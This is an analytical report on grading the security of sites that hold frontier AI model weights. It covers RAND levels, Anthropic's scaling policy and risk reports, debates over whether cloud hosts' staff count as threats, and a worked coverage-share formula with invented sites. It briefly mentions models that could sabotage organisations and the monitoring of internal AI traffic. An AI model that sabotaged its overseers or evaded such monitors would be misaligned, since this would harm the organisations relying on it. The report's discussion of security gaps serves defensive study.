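Some controls depend on a chip maker that has no contract with the developer. Security features differ between chips, and a tenant can't add a missing one. The blogger elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic uses several chip designs across three large clouds, and that confidential computing isn't available on all of the major types. Two rented sites with identical guards and software could therefore deserve different grades if their chips differ.

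Where confidential computing is available and works as intended, the provider's staff can run the machines without being able to read the model's weights. The developer then depends less on how the provider vets its staff and more on the chip maker's design, which neither the developer nor the provider can repair. A white paper from Anthropic sets out principles for running a model this way while protecting users' data, the model's weights and architecture, or both.

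### What existing certificates establish

Hosts often answer questions about security with a certificate. A certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, shows that an auditor found a working management system within a scope the organisation chose. A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on whether a service company's controls satisfy a published set of criteria. Both can be good evidence for ordinary controls such as visitor logs if they cover the building that holds the weights, but neither establishes that an attacker of a given class would probably fail.

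In February 2026, a gap analysis examined how well these and other common standards fit data centres that train frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) concluded that the standards work well in the settings they were meant for, and that AI training isn't one of them. Four of the gaps it describes matter especially for grading:

- Traditional defences concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a building. In a training cluster, huge volumes move between the chips, and the networks that connect them have no points where a defender could inspect that traffic.
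- Operators restart and update servers through a separate management network. An intruder who takes control of it may be able to spread across the whole cluster.
- The standards don't sufficiently cover the systems that store checkpoints.
- Electronic equipment gives off signals that can reveal data. Outside classified facilities, data-centre standards rarely include adequate protection against this.

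A data centre could therefore hold a valid certificate while an entire research department has access to its checkpoints. The auditor might have made no mistake, because the standard may not require anyone to treat a checkpoint as a copy of the company's most valuable asset.

The analysis covers only sites with one owner and one tenant. According to the analysis, the problem is more complicated under other ownership arrangements and at sites that run models for users. The gaps at a rented site are therefore probably larger.

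SP 800-53 is one of the standards in the analysis, and the Foundation still recommends starting from an established set of controls like it and adapting them to AI, as RAND did for SL3 and Thiergart and colleagues did for SL5. The US government's own versions are unfinished. NIST is developing a series of AI overlays, including one for developers, and in October 2026 renamed the series *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS). A separate July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers only the computing environment. It leaves the building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to a related initiative, so a host that followed its advice completely would have evidence for only part of a site's grade.

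### Grading at the top of the scale

No one could award a site SL5 from the published draft alone, because version 0.1 covers mainly the requirements that take years to prepare, such as construction and hardware. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full version on the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that handle classified information.

The requirements already in the draft are strict. The network has no connection to any outside network. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and only staff with the highest level of vetting may enter without an escort, and only when a second such person is present. Shielding keeps radio signals from leaving the rooms. Each weight enclave must be inside a single facility and have a physical limit on how fast data can leave it, to keep the weights inside even if other defences fail.

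The hypothetical trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. If an enclave's outbound limit were a million bits per second (a figure chosen for illustration), sending out the whole file would take about 185 days. A version compressed to half a terabyte would take about 46 days. To grade this limit, an assessor has to know how small a useful copy can be and how soon the site would detect a slow leak.

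A popular public service could not operate under such a limit. Suppose a site runs 625 copies of the model and each copy produces 2,000 tokens a second. At four bytes per token, the answers alone come to 40 million bits per second. A connection that fast could carry the two-terabyte file out in less than five days. The draft is written for a developer that is close to automating AI research and gets more value from using its model internally than from selling access to it. Even that developer would have to move large amounts of data on encrypted physical media to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make such training infeasible.

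RAND's design for highly secure inference data centres, which only run finished models, divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically let data travel in only one direction. Nothing can leave through a diode that lets requests in, so defenders can concentrate on the path that carries the answers out. For the most critical components, RAND also calls for formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a design has a stated property. An assessor would have to check that the proof covers the right property and that the manufacturer built the circuit the proof describes. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a failed test attack, but it can't rule out other routes to the weights, such as bribing a guard.

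RAND's buildings have few features and fixed software because designers can prove things only about a system that is small and doesn't change. These limits could be acceptable to an emergency agency that sends documents to the same model for a year, but not to researchers who rewrite their code every day. A company that updates its product every few weeks and connects it to the web would also struggle with them.

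Inspecting a site more carefully won't settle several open questions about SL5. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether any long-distance link can be made safe against the most capable states. They also find that current commercial AI chips fall short, partly because chip makers leave physical attacks out of their threat models. New security features take years to develop, so the highest grade a site can get may depend on decisions a chip maker made long before anyone built the site.

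The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft, wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of SL5, and that on the present path AI research will probably be automated before any developer reaches it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

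A secure weight module is a proposed tamper-resistant hardware device that would protect model weights from theft or misuse. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it eighth in importance among their priorities for AI security. The building would matter less at a site that used the module, and an assessor could examine the module's design once and give credit for it at every such site. However, the module would have to work across many chips, and the weights would need the same protection whenever they moved between chips.

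## The level required and what developers report

A site that merits an SL3 rating may be secure enough for one model but not for another, so its copies count towards the coverage share only for models that need SL3 or lower. No common rule appears to set the required level for every developer. Developers mostly set their own in safety frameworks, which call for stronger protection as a model gains more dangerous abilities.

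### Two standards in one policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, lists four capability thresholds. For each, Anthropic describes what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
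|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds of these weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Security roughly in line with RAND SL4 |
| Sabotage an organisation that relies on it heavily | Report on the model's behaviour and on monitoring | A strong argument that it won't; no level for weight theft |
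| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Research into far stronger security, and central logs of AI development | Security roughly in line with RAND SL4 |

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a tier of protections that Anthropic defined for itself. RAND's scale appears only in the recommendations for the industry, so a model that reached the second or fourth threshold would have two possible adequate levels. The coverage share could depend on which one is used. Suppose a developer keeps such a model at 20 sites, with 3 at SL4, 15 at SL3 and 2 at SL2. Then 18 sites (90 percent) pass if SL3 is adequate, but 3 (15 percent) pass if SL4 is required.

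Even SL4 may be too low for the fourth threshold. Anthropic wants developers to argue convincingly that stolen weights won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if the thieves have the backing of "top-tier states". A model that can automate AI research seems likely to attract a top-priority operation by such a state, which only SL5 is meant to stop. The policy leaves some room for a higher level, because the requirement depends on the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime. Developers and states inside such a regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their weights, so a treaty could lower the required level and make an inadequate site adequate without any change at the site.

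Anthropic commits to the stricter standard in some situations. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold for automated AI research, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument along the lines of its recommendations. This promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The level of security Anthropic commits to can therefore depend on how far behind its competitors are, which has no obvious connection to how dangerous a theft would be.

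The recommended level could also rise quickly. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, Anthropic says its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The successor to a model that now needs precautions against opportunistic theft might then need SL4. Sites change much more slowly, since RAND allows six to twelve months for the SL3 controls alone.

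The policy refers to the theft of model weights in general. It doesn't distinguish copies in Anthropic's own buildings from those in a cloud provider's, or a finished model from a late checkpoint. Because a thief needs only one copy, the policy is most naturally read as requiring this protection for all of them.

### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the law

Google DeepMind has linked its thresholds to RAND's scale more directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. A site at SL2 could therefore be adequate for a Google model that helps with biological weapons, while Anthropic would want ASL-3 protections for a similar model.

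The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorted dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical". A model with High capability needed security controls that met OpenAI's own standard, which covered practices such as layered defences, access management and outside audits. The standard wasn't expressed as a RAND level, so an assessor would have to translate it before comparing OpenAI's sites with Google's. OpenAI had not yet written a standard for Critical capability. The lack of one became pressing in August 2026, when OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

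Both companies may have revised these texts since. Such documents change often. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. Anyone publishing a coverage share would have to name the version its adequate level came from, or readers couldn't compare that share with an earlier one.

The law mostly lets developers choose their own security level. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter must define which attackers their security is meant to stop, including non-state outsiders and insiders, but the code doesn't set a RAND level. Its recommended measures include a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model weights are stored. A developer that kept this registry properly would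 already have most of the inventory needed to calculate a coverage share, although the public wouldn't see it.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. "Unreleased" presumably covers the weights of all closed models, including models already available to customers, because the developer has never published those weights. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by accurately describing modest protections. Anthropic handles the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

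### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic's policy commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), is dated February. A cybersecurity blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarises the second report's section on weight security and gives the report's publication date as 14 August and its length as 186 pages.

In February, Anthropic described ASL-3 as protection against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, as well as unsophisticated insiders. It listed three groups as out of scope:

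- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through new chains of attacks or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build attacks from unknown software flaws
- sophisticated insiders, meaning those who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access

The August report sets much the same threshold, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic reportedly adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently withstand sophisticated insiders and states using such attacks.

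ASL-3 and SL3 have similar names, and both are meant to stop criminal groups. But SL3 also covers insiders with real access, such as an engineer who can request access to the weights. A site could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. An assessor who entered "SL3" for every site that Anthropic considers ASL-3 would probably overstate the coverage share.

The level Anthropic applies also varies by model. In February it required ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, its most capable models at the time, and for some older models, but not for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Copies of Haiku 4.5 would therefore have to meet a lower standard than copies of Opus 4.6, even on neighbouring servers.

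### Ten controls and six hidden caveats

Both reports list ten notable controls for protecting weights. The descriptions below follow Anthropic's February version.

| Control | What it is meant to do |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Make copying terabytes of weights slower and easier to notice |
| Two-person approval | Stop one compromised employee from opening the weights alone |
| Approved software only | Block malware on employees' devices |
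| Hardware security keys | Defeat fake login pages |
| Approved devices only | Keep other machines from logging in to systems that hold weights |
| Restrictions on cloud storage | Stop weights from being saved outside the secure perimeter |
| Hourly re-authentication | Shorten the time in which a stolen privileged login is useful |
| Network segmentation | Slow an intruder who starts from a less sensitive system |
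| Central monitoring | Flag suspicious patterns across all systems |
| Rules on network location | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved places, even with a valid login |

These controls focus more on remote access to the weights than on the security of the buildings that hold them. Several protect employees' laptops and logins, so they would work much the same wherever a copy is stored. None involves guards, locks or searches of the premises, although Anthropic says physical attacks are one of the six categories of attack it plans for. The list isn't complete. Anthropic published non-binding plans on its policy page in October 2024 that also included sweeping its premises for intruders and surveillance devices, and planting fake weights to expose anyone looking for them.

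The restriction on cloud storage matters most for the inventory. If it works everywhere, nobody can save a copy in a forgotten account, so the developer's list of cloud copies should stay close to complete. The restriction wouldn't help with copies that leave on physical media. Neither the ten controls nor the 2024 plans mention a central list of copies, though the 2024 plans do include a full software inventory.

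Outsiders can't simply record the ten controls as met. In February, Anthropic withheld some text about two-person approval and redacted the whole appendix just before the one on weight security, both for public safety. In the August report, it redacted caveats to six of the ten controls without showing which six, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. This is reasonable, since a thief could use the caveats to find weak points. But it means any given control is more likely than not to have an undisclosed caveat, which might apply to a few old machines or to every rented site.

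### Hosts of uneven maturity

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic expects weight security to get harder, partly because new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity. If so, its storage sites already differ in security grade, and a single company-wide grade would hide the difference. New hosts would also add copies of the weights to the denominator faster than anyone could bring those hosts up to standard.

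In the same post, Anthropic gives two other reasons. Models are improving faster than defences, so more attackers can mount sophisticated operations. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic checks its customers more carefully and makes its models harder to imitate from their answers. These safeguards may therefore raise the level of security its sites need.

Anthropic has also published something close to a list of hosts. An appendix to the February report shows that customers could use Opus 4.6 directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Claude Gov, a version for national security work, ran in Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret material. The appendix sorts models by the service people use to reach them, which helps identify hosts, but it doesn't give the number of data centres or copies behind each service.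 Anthropic's direct service may itself run on rented machines.

The model that most needs protection might be missing from any list of public services. The August report covers an internal "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it has no current plans to release Model 2 externally. If only employees use the model, it needs far fewer machines, so it may have few copies at few sites. Each model needs its own figure because, in a combined total with a popular older model, those few copies would barely affect the coverage share, however well or poorly Anthropic protected them.

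Anthropic publishes unflattering coverage figures for its monitoring of internal AI activity, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the lack of a figure for weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, automatic monitors check every response in one category of internal traffic, 25 percent of certain actions in another and only 0.2 percent in a third. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings all took place in the third category. A comparable table for weights could show what share of the copies in each type of environment meets the adequate level, without revealing where they are stored.

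Another incident in the report shows why access to a model and possession of its weights need separate records. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights. The contractors could query the models without having a copy, so the incident wouldn't change the inventory or the grade of any storage site, and a coverage share of 100% wouldn't have prevented it.

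### Goals for 2027

The main security goal in Anthropic's Roadmap is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements across many areas by 1 July 2027. Anthropic reasons that security depends on the weakest link, so it has to get many small things right.

If security depends on the weakest link, an attacker will be most interested in the minority of improvements that Anthropic's target allows it to leave undone. The phrase "strong majority" also doesn't fix a percentage. If the list had 40 items, a company might reasonably use it for 28 of them (70 percent) or for 36 (90 percent). Both figures would count improvements, not the share of sites or copies that had become adequately secure. An improvement might be finished in Anthropic's own data centres and barely started at a rented one.

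A goal like this can still be useful, because it commits managers in many departments to a date and Anthropic promises to report whether it succeeds. Under Anthropic's policy, the goals are public targets on which it grades itself, not hard commitments. But the date may be too late, since Anthropic thinks its systems could reach the threshold for automated research several months earlier.

On 19 October 2026, Anthropic added goals on the physical security of data centres and on platform security. It said both matter more as it builds its own data centres and uses more "bare-metal" machines, which a tenant controls directly without the cloud provider's usual software in between. Anthropic therefore has to do work that a host would otherwise do, guarding the buildings it owns and securing more of the software on bare-metal machines.

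Anthropic is also exploring far stronger protection. It planned to build a small prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, with isolated networks. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on the broader list of improvements. At the time, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to find out how much they would slow researchers down, but it hadn't focused on physical security of the same standard. Anthropic now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", which could give a few copies of the weights a much higher security grade than the rest.

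The February version of Anthropic's Roadmap, preserved in its *Previous goals*, listed among its candidate projects a study of whether confidential computing could protect models throughout research and development. That study might have done more for rented sites than the projects Anthropic started in April, which were the isolated prototype and a method for proving which set of weights produced a given answer. The method could reveal that someone had tampered with a model, but it wouldn't detect someone copying the weights, because copying leaves the answers unchanged.

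Anthropic also wants to have complete central records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027, and to have AI systems search them for signs of theft or sabotage. If those records included every time someone saved, moved or fine-tuned a model, they could help with the inventory by showing checkpoints and research copies that a list of production models leaves out.

### Does a host's own staff count as a threat?

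Most of the debate about Anthropic's promises has concerned the companies whose machines it rents. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, assumed that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its computing providers. It read Anthropic's policy, with "a bit of ambiguity", as a promise to withstand corporate espionage teams, including teams at the companies that host its weights. It argued that Anthropic was unlikely to withstand those teams and was therefore probably in breach.

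Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that a change to the policy in May 2025 had dealt with the concern. The change widened the policy's exclusion from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic described it on its policy page as a minor revision to a footnote.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes. ASL-3 addressed the danger that large numbers of people might get help with weapons from an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through people bypassing a model's safeguards than through stolen weights, and believed that the few employees capable of theft added little to the risk. This argument is weaker if a thief would post the weights online for anyone to download than if they would keep them or sell them to one buyer.

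*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* infers from Clinton's reply and another comment that Anthropic regards a provider's employees as insiders and its executives as sophisticated insiders, whom the policy excludes, though this is not Anthropic's wording. A second Anthropic employee took the promise to cover partners' staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. This employee believed that Anthropic was highly protected against such staff, but acknowledged being unfamiliar with the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls and said that the decision lay with others. The employee also noted that a theft by someone out of scope would still be a security incident.

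These accounts don't clearly agree. The February report defines sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", and it is unclear whether that definition covers a technician who repairs the servers.

| Reading of the policy | Host's technician | Host's executives |
|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own employees are insiders | In scope, as an outsider | In scope, as outsiders |
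| Second employee's comment | In scope if not authorised to access the weights | Unclear |
| LessWrong author's interpretation of Anthropic's view | An insider, in scope unless sophisticated | Out of scope |
| February definition, with servicing a machine counted as access | Out of scope | Out of scope if they can obtain access |

The first reading has some support, because one commenter posted a chatbot's summary of the 2025 policy in which "insiders" meant internal employees. Critics also found it strange to treat the head of a rival company as a trusted insider just because that company rents out servers. Google, for example, both hosts Anthropic's models and competes with Anthropic. The February report also complicates this reading, since it excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and a large cloud company might be one of them.

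The readings produce very different coverage shares. Suppose a developer has 1,000 copies, 900 of them on rented machines, and every site can stop everyone except the host itself. All 1,000 copies are adequately secured if the host's staff and executives are out of scope. If they are in scope, at most the 100 copies that are not on rented machines are adequately secured, which is 10 percent of the total.

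Participants also disagreed about how far technology can protect weights from a host. A critic argued that defending against someone with almost unlimited physical access is close to impossible, because the machines have to decrypt the weights to use them. Another participant replied that the weights run in a locked-down part of the hardware that receives keys only when needed, rather than being left unencrypted in memory, and that the data centre is already designed to limit insider risk. The level of protection probably varies by site, since confidential computing isn't available on all the types of chip that Anthropic uses.

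In version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic stopped defining future requirements as lists of controls for each safety level. It now uses ASL-3 only to describe its present protections, so whether it broke its earlier promise is mainly a question about the past. It is still unclear which of a host's people those protections are meant to stop, and nobody can grade a rented site against ASL-3 without knowing this.

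### What outsiders estimate, and what they can't test

Outside estimates put the leading developers at roughly SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article in an AI security newsletter, calls their security "broadly equivalent" to that level. The Financial Times' sources put it "at or just below" SL3, Rosen's estimate was also slightly lower, and Thiergart's, from 2025, was lower still. The differences may reflect real progress over a year, or only differences in what each person meant by reaching a level.

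Falling just below SL3 has little effect on a company's reputation, but it greatly lowers the share of weight copies that count as adequately secured. Most copies may pass if the typical site is just above SL3, but none pass if every site has the same shortfall, such as a weak insider-threat programme.

There is more agreement about SL4. The outside estimates all place developers below it, and Anthropic has reportedly acknowledged that no frontier developer can stop the most capable attackers. The share of widely used copies at SL4 is therefore probably close to zero. Copies in classified facilities might be exceptions, although accreditation for secret work isn't the same as a RAND grade. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and that leaving nation states out of scope is no longer good enough. He objects to the level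 treated as adequate, so on his view a developer could report that all of its copies meet ASL-3 and still have inadequate security for its best model.

Critics also complain that the frameworks are too flexible to test. An earlier post by thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, identified flexibility as the fundamental design principle of version 3.0. He expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that rules sometimes have to be relaxed, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a model is about to cross a threshold. Relaxing the requirement from SL4 to SL3 would raise the coverage share as much as upgrading every SL3 site to SL4.

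Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It writes in its current policy that fixed lists of controls for future models proved too rigid, and that developers should instead argue that particular kinds of attackers are unlikely to succeed. But Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually judge the arguments. In its commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow. GovAI finds the Roadmap and Risk Reports valuable and hopes other companies will adopt them, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

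A developer can make a testable promise about security without specifying its methods. For example, it could promise that on a stated date every site holding a given model will be able to stop criminal groups and any technician employed by the host, as judged by a named assessor. It could choose different controls at each site and keep the details secret, but if one rented site failed, it would have to report a coverage share below 100 percent.

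## Combining site grades into a coverage figure

A developer that has listed its copies, graded its sites and chosen an adequate security level can calculate its coverage share by dividing the adequately secured amount by the total. The hard part is deciding whether to count sites, copies or chips. The same ten sites can have a share of 20 percent or 99 percent, depending on that choice and on the adequate level.

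### What existing measures count

Nobody appears to have published a coverage metric for model weights, let alone a result. Existing measures grade a document, company or network as a whole.

The closest in form to a coverage figure is a set of percentage scores for safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent. In the part of the assessment that includes protection against theft, the median was 21 percent.

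The arithmetic resembles that of a coverage share, but it adds up written commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these may not reflect what companies do, and that they scored the presence of commitments rather than their quality. A company could raise its score by publishing a better document without securing any copies of its weights. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they accept, which matters for coverage because without such a definition it is hard to justify treating any particular level of security as adequate. Some developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so outsiders have no stated level to measure them against.

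The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades whole companies. Security is only part of each grade, since the edition that Stelling and colleagues describe had 33 indicators in six domains. The institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) records security commitments in words, for example that Anthropic deployed Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3. Neither the grades nor these descriptions can be broken down by site.

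Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard allows an SL5 network to connect data centres and remote offices in different cities, provided that every facility meets all the requirements. A network of ten facilities would fail if one office were non-compliant, just as it would if all ten were.

Another approach is to count the sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping a model's weights at a small number of places, such as the data centre where it was trained and perhaps a few others. This would let other countries monitor how the model is used, which they can't do if copies are running in places they don't know about. A count of sites is easy to understand and hard to manipulate, but three badly guarded sites would score better than ten well-guarded ones. The proposal therefore also calls for extremely strong security that another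 party can verify.

Regulation could produce the data for a coverage share. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven US security regimes to sketch three for AI developers. In the strictest, developers would register their models, submit security plans and quarterly risk reports, and undergo inspections and government test attacks. Of the other two, one would authorise developers to sell to federal agencies and the other would list certified companies in a public registry. Authorisation and certification each give a yes-or-no result, as the SL5 rule does, although an inspector would presumably have to look at individual sites to reach it.

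One reason for the gap may be that the field hasn't settled the basic standards and audit protocols needed to measure the share of adequately secured copies. Gekker and colleagues list technical standards with "measurable security baselines" as work still to do, and their experts ranked audit protocols for AI companies seventh in importance.

Developers already make coverage claims about individual safeguards. In an October update, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that the company now signs all its internal token traffic (the text passing in and out of its models), a claim of 100 percent coverage. The company's February list of possible projects included a pilot in which staff would use interfaces for all work with its models, including research and training, and never handle the raw weights. Anthropic chose other projects, but it could easily have expressed progress on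 such a pilot as a percentage.

### A formula and ten invented sites

The formula below is not an established standard. It simply turns the definition of the coverage share into arithmetic:

coverage share = (sum of w over sites at or above the adequate level) ÷ (sum of w over all sites)

Here w is how much each site counts, not a model weight. Setting w to 1 for every site gives a share of sites, and setting it to the number of copies at each site gives a share of copies.

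Suppose a developer has 1,000 copies of one model at ten sites. All the numbers are invented.

| Security level | Sites | Copies | Coverage by sites if this level is adequate | Coverage by copies if this level is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL4 | 2 company campuses | 700 | 20% | 70% |
| SL3 | 4 cloud regions | 240 | 60% | 94% |
| SL2 | 3 cloud regions | 57 | 90% | 99.7% |
| SL1 | 1 contractor | 3 | 100% | 100% |

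If the model needs SL3, the campuses and the four better cloud regions pass. They hold 940 of the 1,000 copies (700 + 240) and make up six of the ten sites, so coverage is 94 percent by copies and 60 percent by sites. If the model needs SL4, only the campuses pass, and coverage falls to 70 percent by copies and 20 percent by sites.

The copy figure is much higher because each campus holds 350 copies and the contractor holds three. Real developers, too, may well keep most copies in a few large, well-guarded buildings and a small remainder elsewhere, such as on the researchers' laptops that Thiergart mentioned.

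Averaging the security levels means little because they are only ranks, although it avoids having to choose an adequate level. The average here is 3.6 if every copy counts equally and 2.7 if every site does. One site at SL4 and another at SL2 average out at SL3, but a criminal group that SL3 would stop could still steal the weights from the SL2 site.

### Choosing what to count

Counting sites is useful for showing how many places a thief could try, but the result depends on where the developer draws the boundaries between sites. If each of the two SL4 campuses had ten separately controlled halls, the developer could list 20 SL4 sites instead of two. Then 24 of 28 sites would meet SL3, and coverage by sites would rise from 60 to 86 percent with no change in security.

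Most people who ask what share of a model's weights is secure probably mean the share of copies. But that figure changes with customer demand. If the developer starts 1,000 more copies on its campuses to handle a busy month, coverage rises to 1,940 ÷ 2,000 = 97 percent, even though the 60 copies at the weaker sites are as exposed as before.

Counting computing capacity, meaning the chips assigned to the model at each site, gives almost no weight to small stores of files. Suppose every running copy uses 16 chips. All the copies at the campuses and the SL3 regions are running, but only seven of the 57 copies at the SL2 regions are, and the rest are backups. The adequate sites then have 940 × 16 = 15,040 chips and the SL2 regions have 7 × 16 = 112, so coverage at SL3 is 15,040 ÷ 15,152 = 99.3 percent. The contractor has three files on a disk and no chips, so it doesn't affect the result, however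 poorly the disk is secured.

Outsiders can estimate a site's capacity from its power supply. Capacity is a sensible measure of the risk that an intruder will misuse the model on the developer's own machines, but a poor measure of the risk of theft, because a thief can run a stolen copy elsewhere.

A minimum size has a similar effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* leaves open whether a monitoring regime should cover only data centres with computing power equal to more than 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip in the example equals one H100 and the four SL3 regions hold 60 copies each, each region has 960 chips. A cut-off of 1,000 would leave only the two campuses in the calculation, and coverage would be 100 percent even at SL4.

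Counting time means multiplying the number of copies at each site by the number of days the site holds them, which gives a total in copy-days. This includes temporary copies that a count on a single day can miss. Suppose the campuses and SL3 regions hold their copies all year, the SL2 regions hold theirs for 100 days, and the contractor holds its three for 30 days. The adequate sites have 940 × 365 = 343,100 copy-days and the others have 57 × 100 + 3 × 30 = 5,790, so coverage over the year is 98.3 percent. A count on 31 December, after the weaker sites had deleted their copies, would have given 100 percent. If a site's grade changes during the year, each day's copies are counted under the grade the site had that day.

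However, at 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes, so 30 days at the contractor is ample time for a theft. A time-weighted share shows how long copies were exposed, but a month of poor security lowers it only slightly if the rest of the year was good.

| What w counts | Coverage if SL3 is adequate | Coverage if SL4 is adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 60% | 20% |
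| Copies | 94% | 70% |
| Chips assigned to the model | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Copy-days over a year | 98.3% | 73.2% |

A thief needs only one copy, so the share of sites is probably the best single guide to the risk of theft, despite the problem with boundaries. The share of copies is still worth reporting beside it. A developer that publishes only one of these figures has an incentive to choose the highest.

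### The weakest-site level and the full table

The weakest-site level is the lowest grade of any site that holds a copy. In the example it is SL1, because of the contractor. Well-guarded copies elsewhere cannot raise it, so it is a useful check on a high coverage share.

The weakest-site level can also stay the same when security improves. If the developer upgraded all three SL2 regions to SL4, coverage at SL3 would rise to 99.7 percent by copies and 90 percent by sites, but the weakest-site level would still be SL1. If it instead upgraded only the contractor to SL3, coverage by copies would rise only from 94 to 94.3 percent, while coverage by sites would rise to 70 percent and the weakest-site level to SL2. A manager who watched only the share of copies would see little reason to improve the contractor's security.

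Some AI security proposals already work like a weakest-site rule, including the SL5 draft's requirement for every facility. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a minimum standard of roughly SL4 for models that companies use internally and that are riskier than their leading public models. The example developer would fail this standard because 300 of its copies, at eight of its sites, fall below it.

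Listing sites and copies by level, as in the table of invented sites, gives more information than any single figure. A reader who thinks the model needs SL4 can calculate the share that meets it without asking the developer. This matters when a policy contains two standards, as Anthropic's does for some thresholds. The list also shows whether failing copies fall one level short or several.

The table needs a row for sites that nobody has graded. Suppose the developer learns that a partner holds 40 more copies in an eleventh building, but the developer doesn't know how secure the building is. If the building is below SL3, coverage is 940 ÷ 1,040 = 90.4 percent by copies. If it meets SL3, coverage is 980 ÷ 1,040 = 94.2 percent. Leaving the building out would keep the figure at 94 percent, close to the better of the two outcomes. The range is wider by sites, from 55 to 64 percent.

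### Buildings with bomb material

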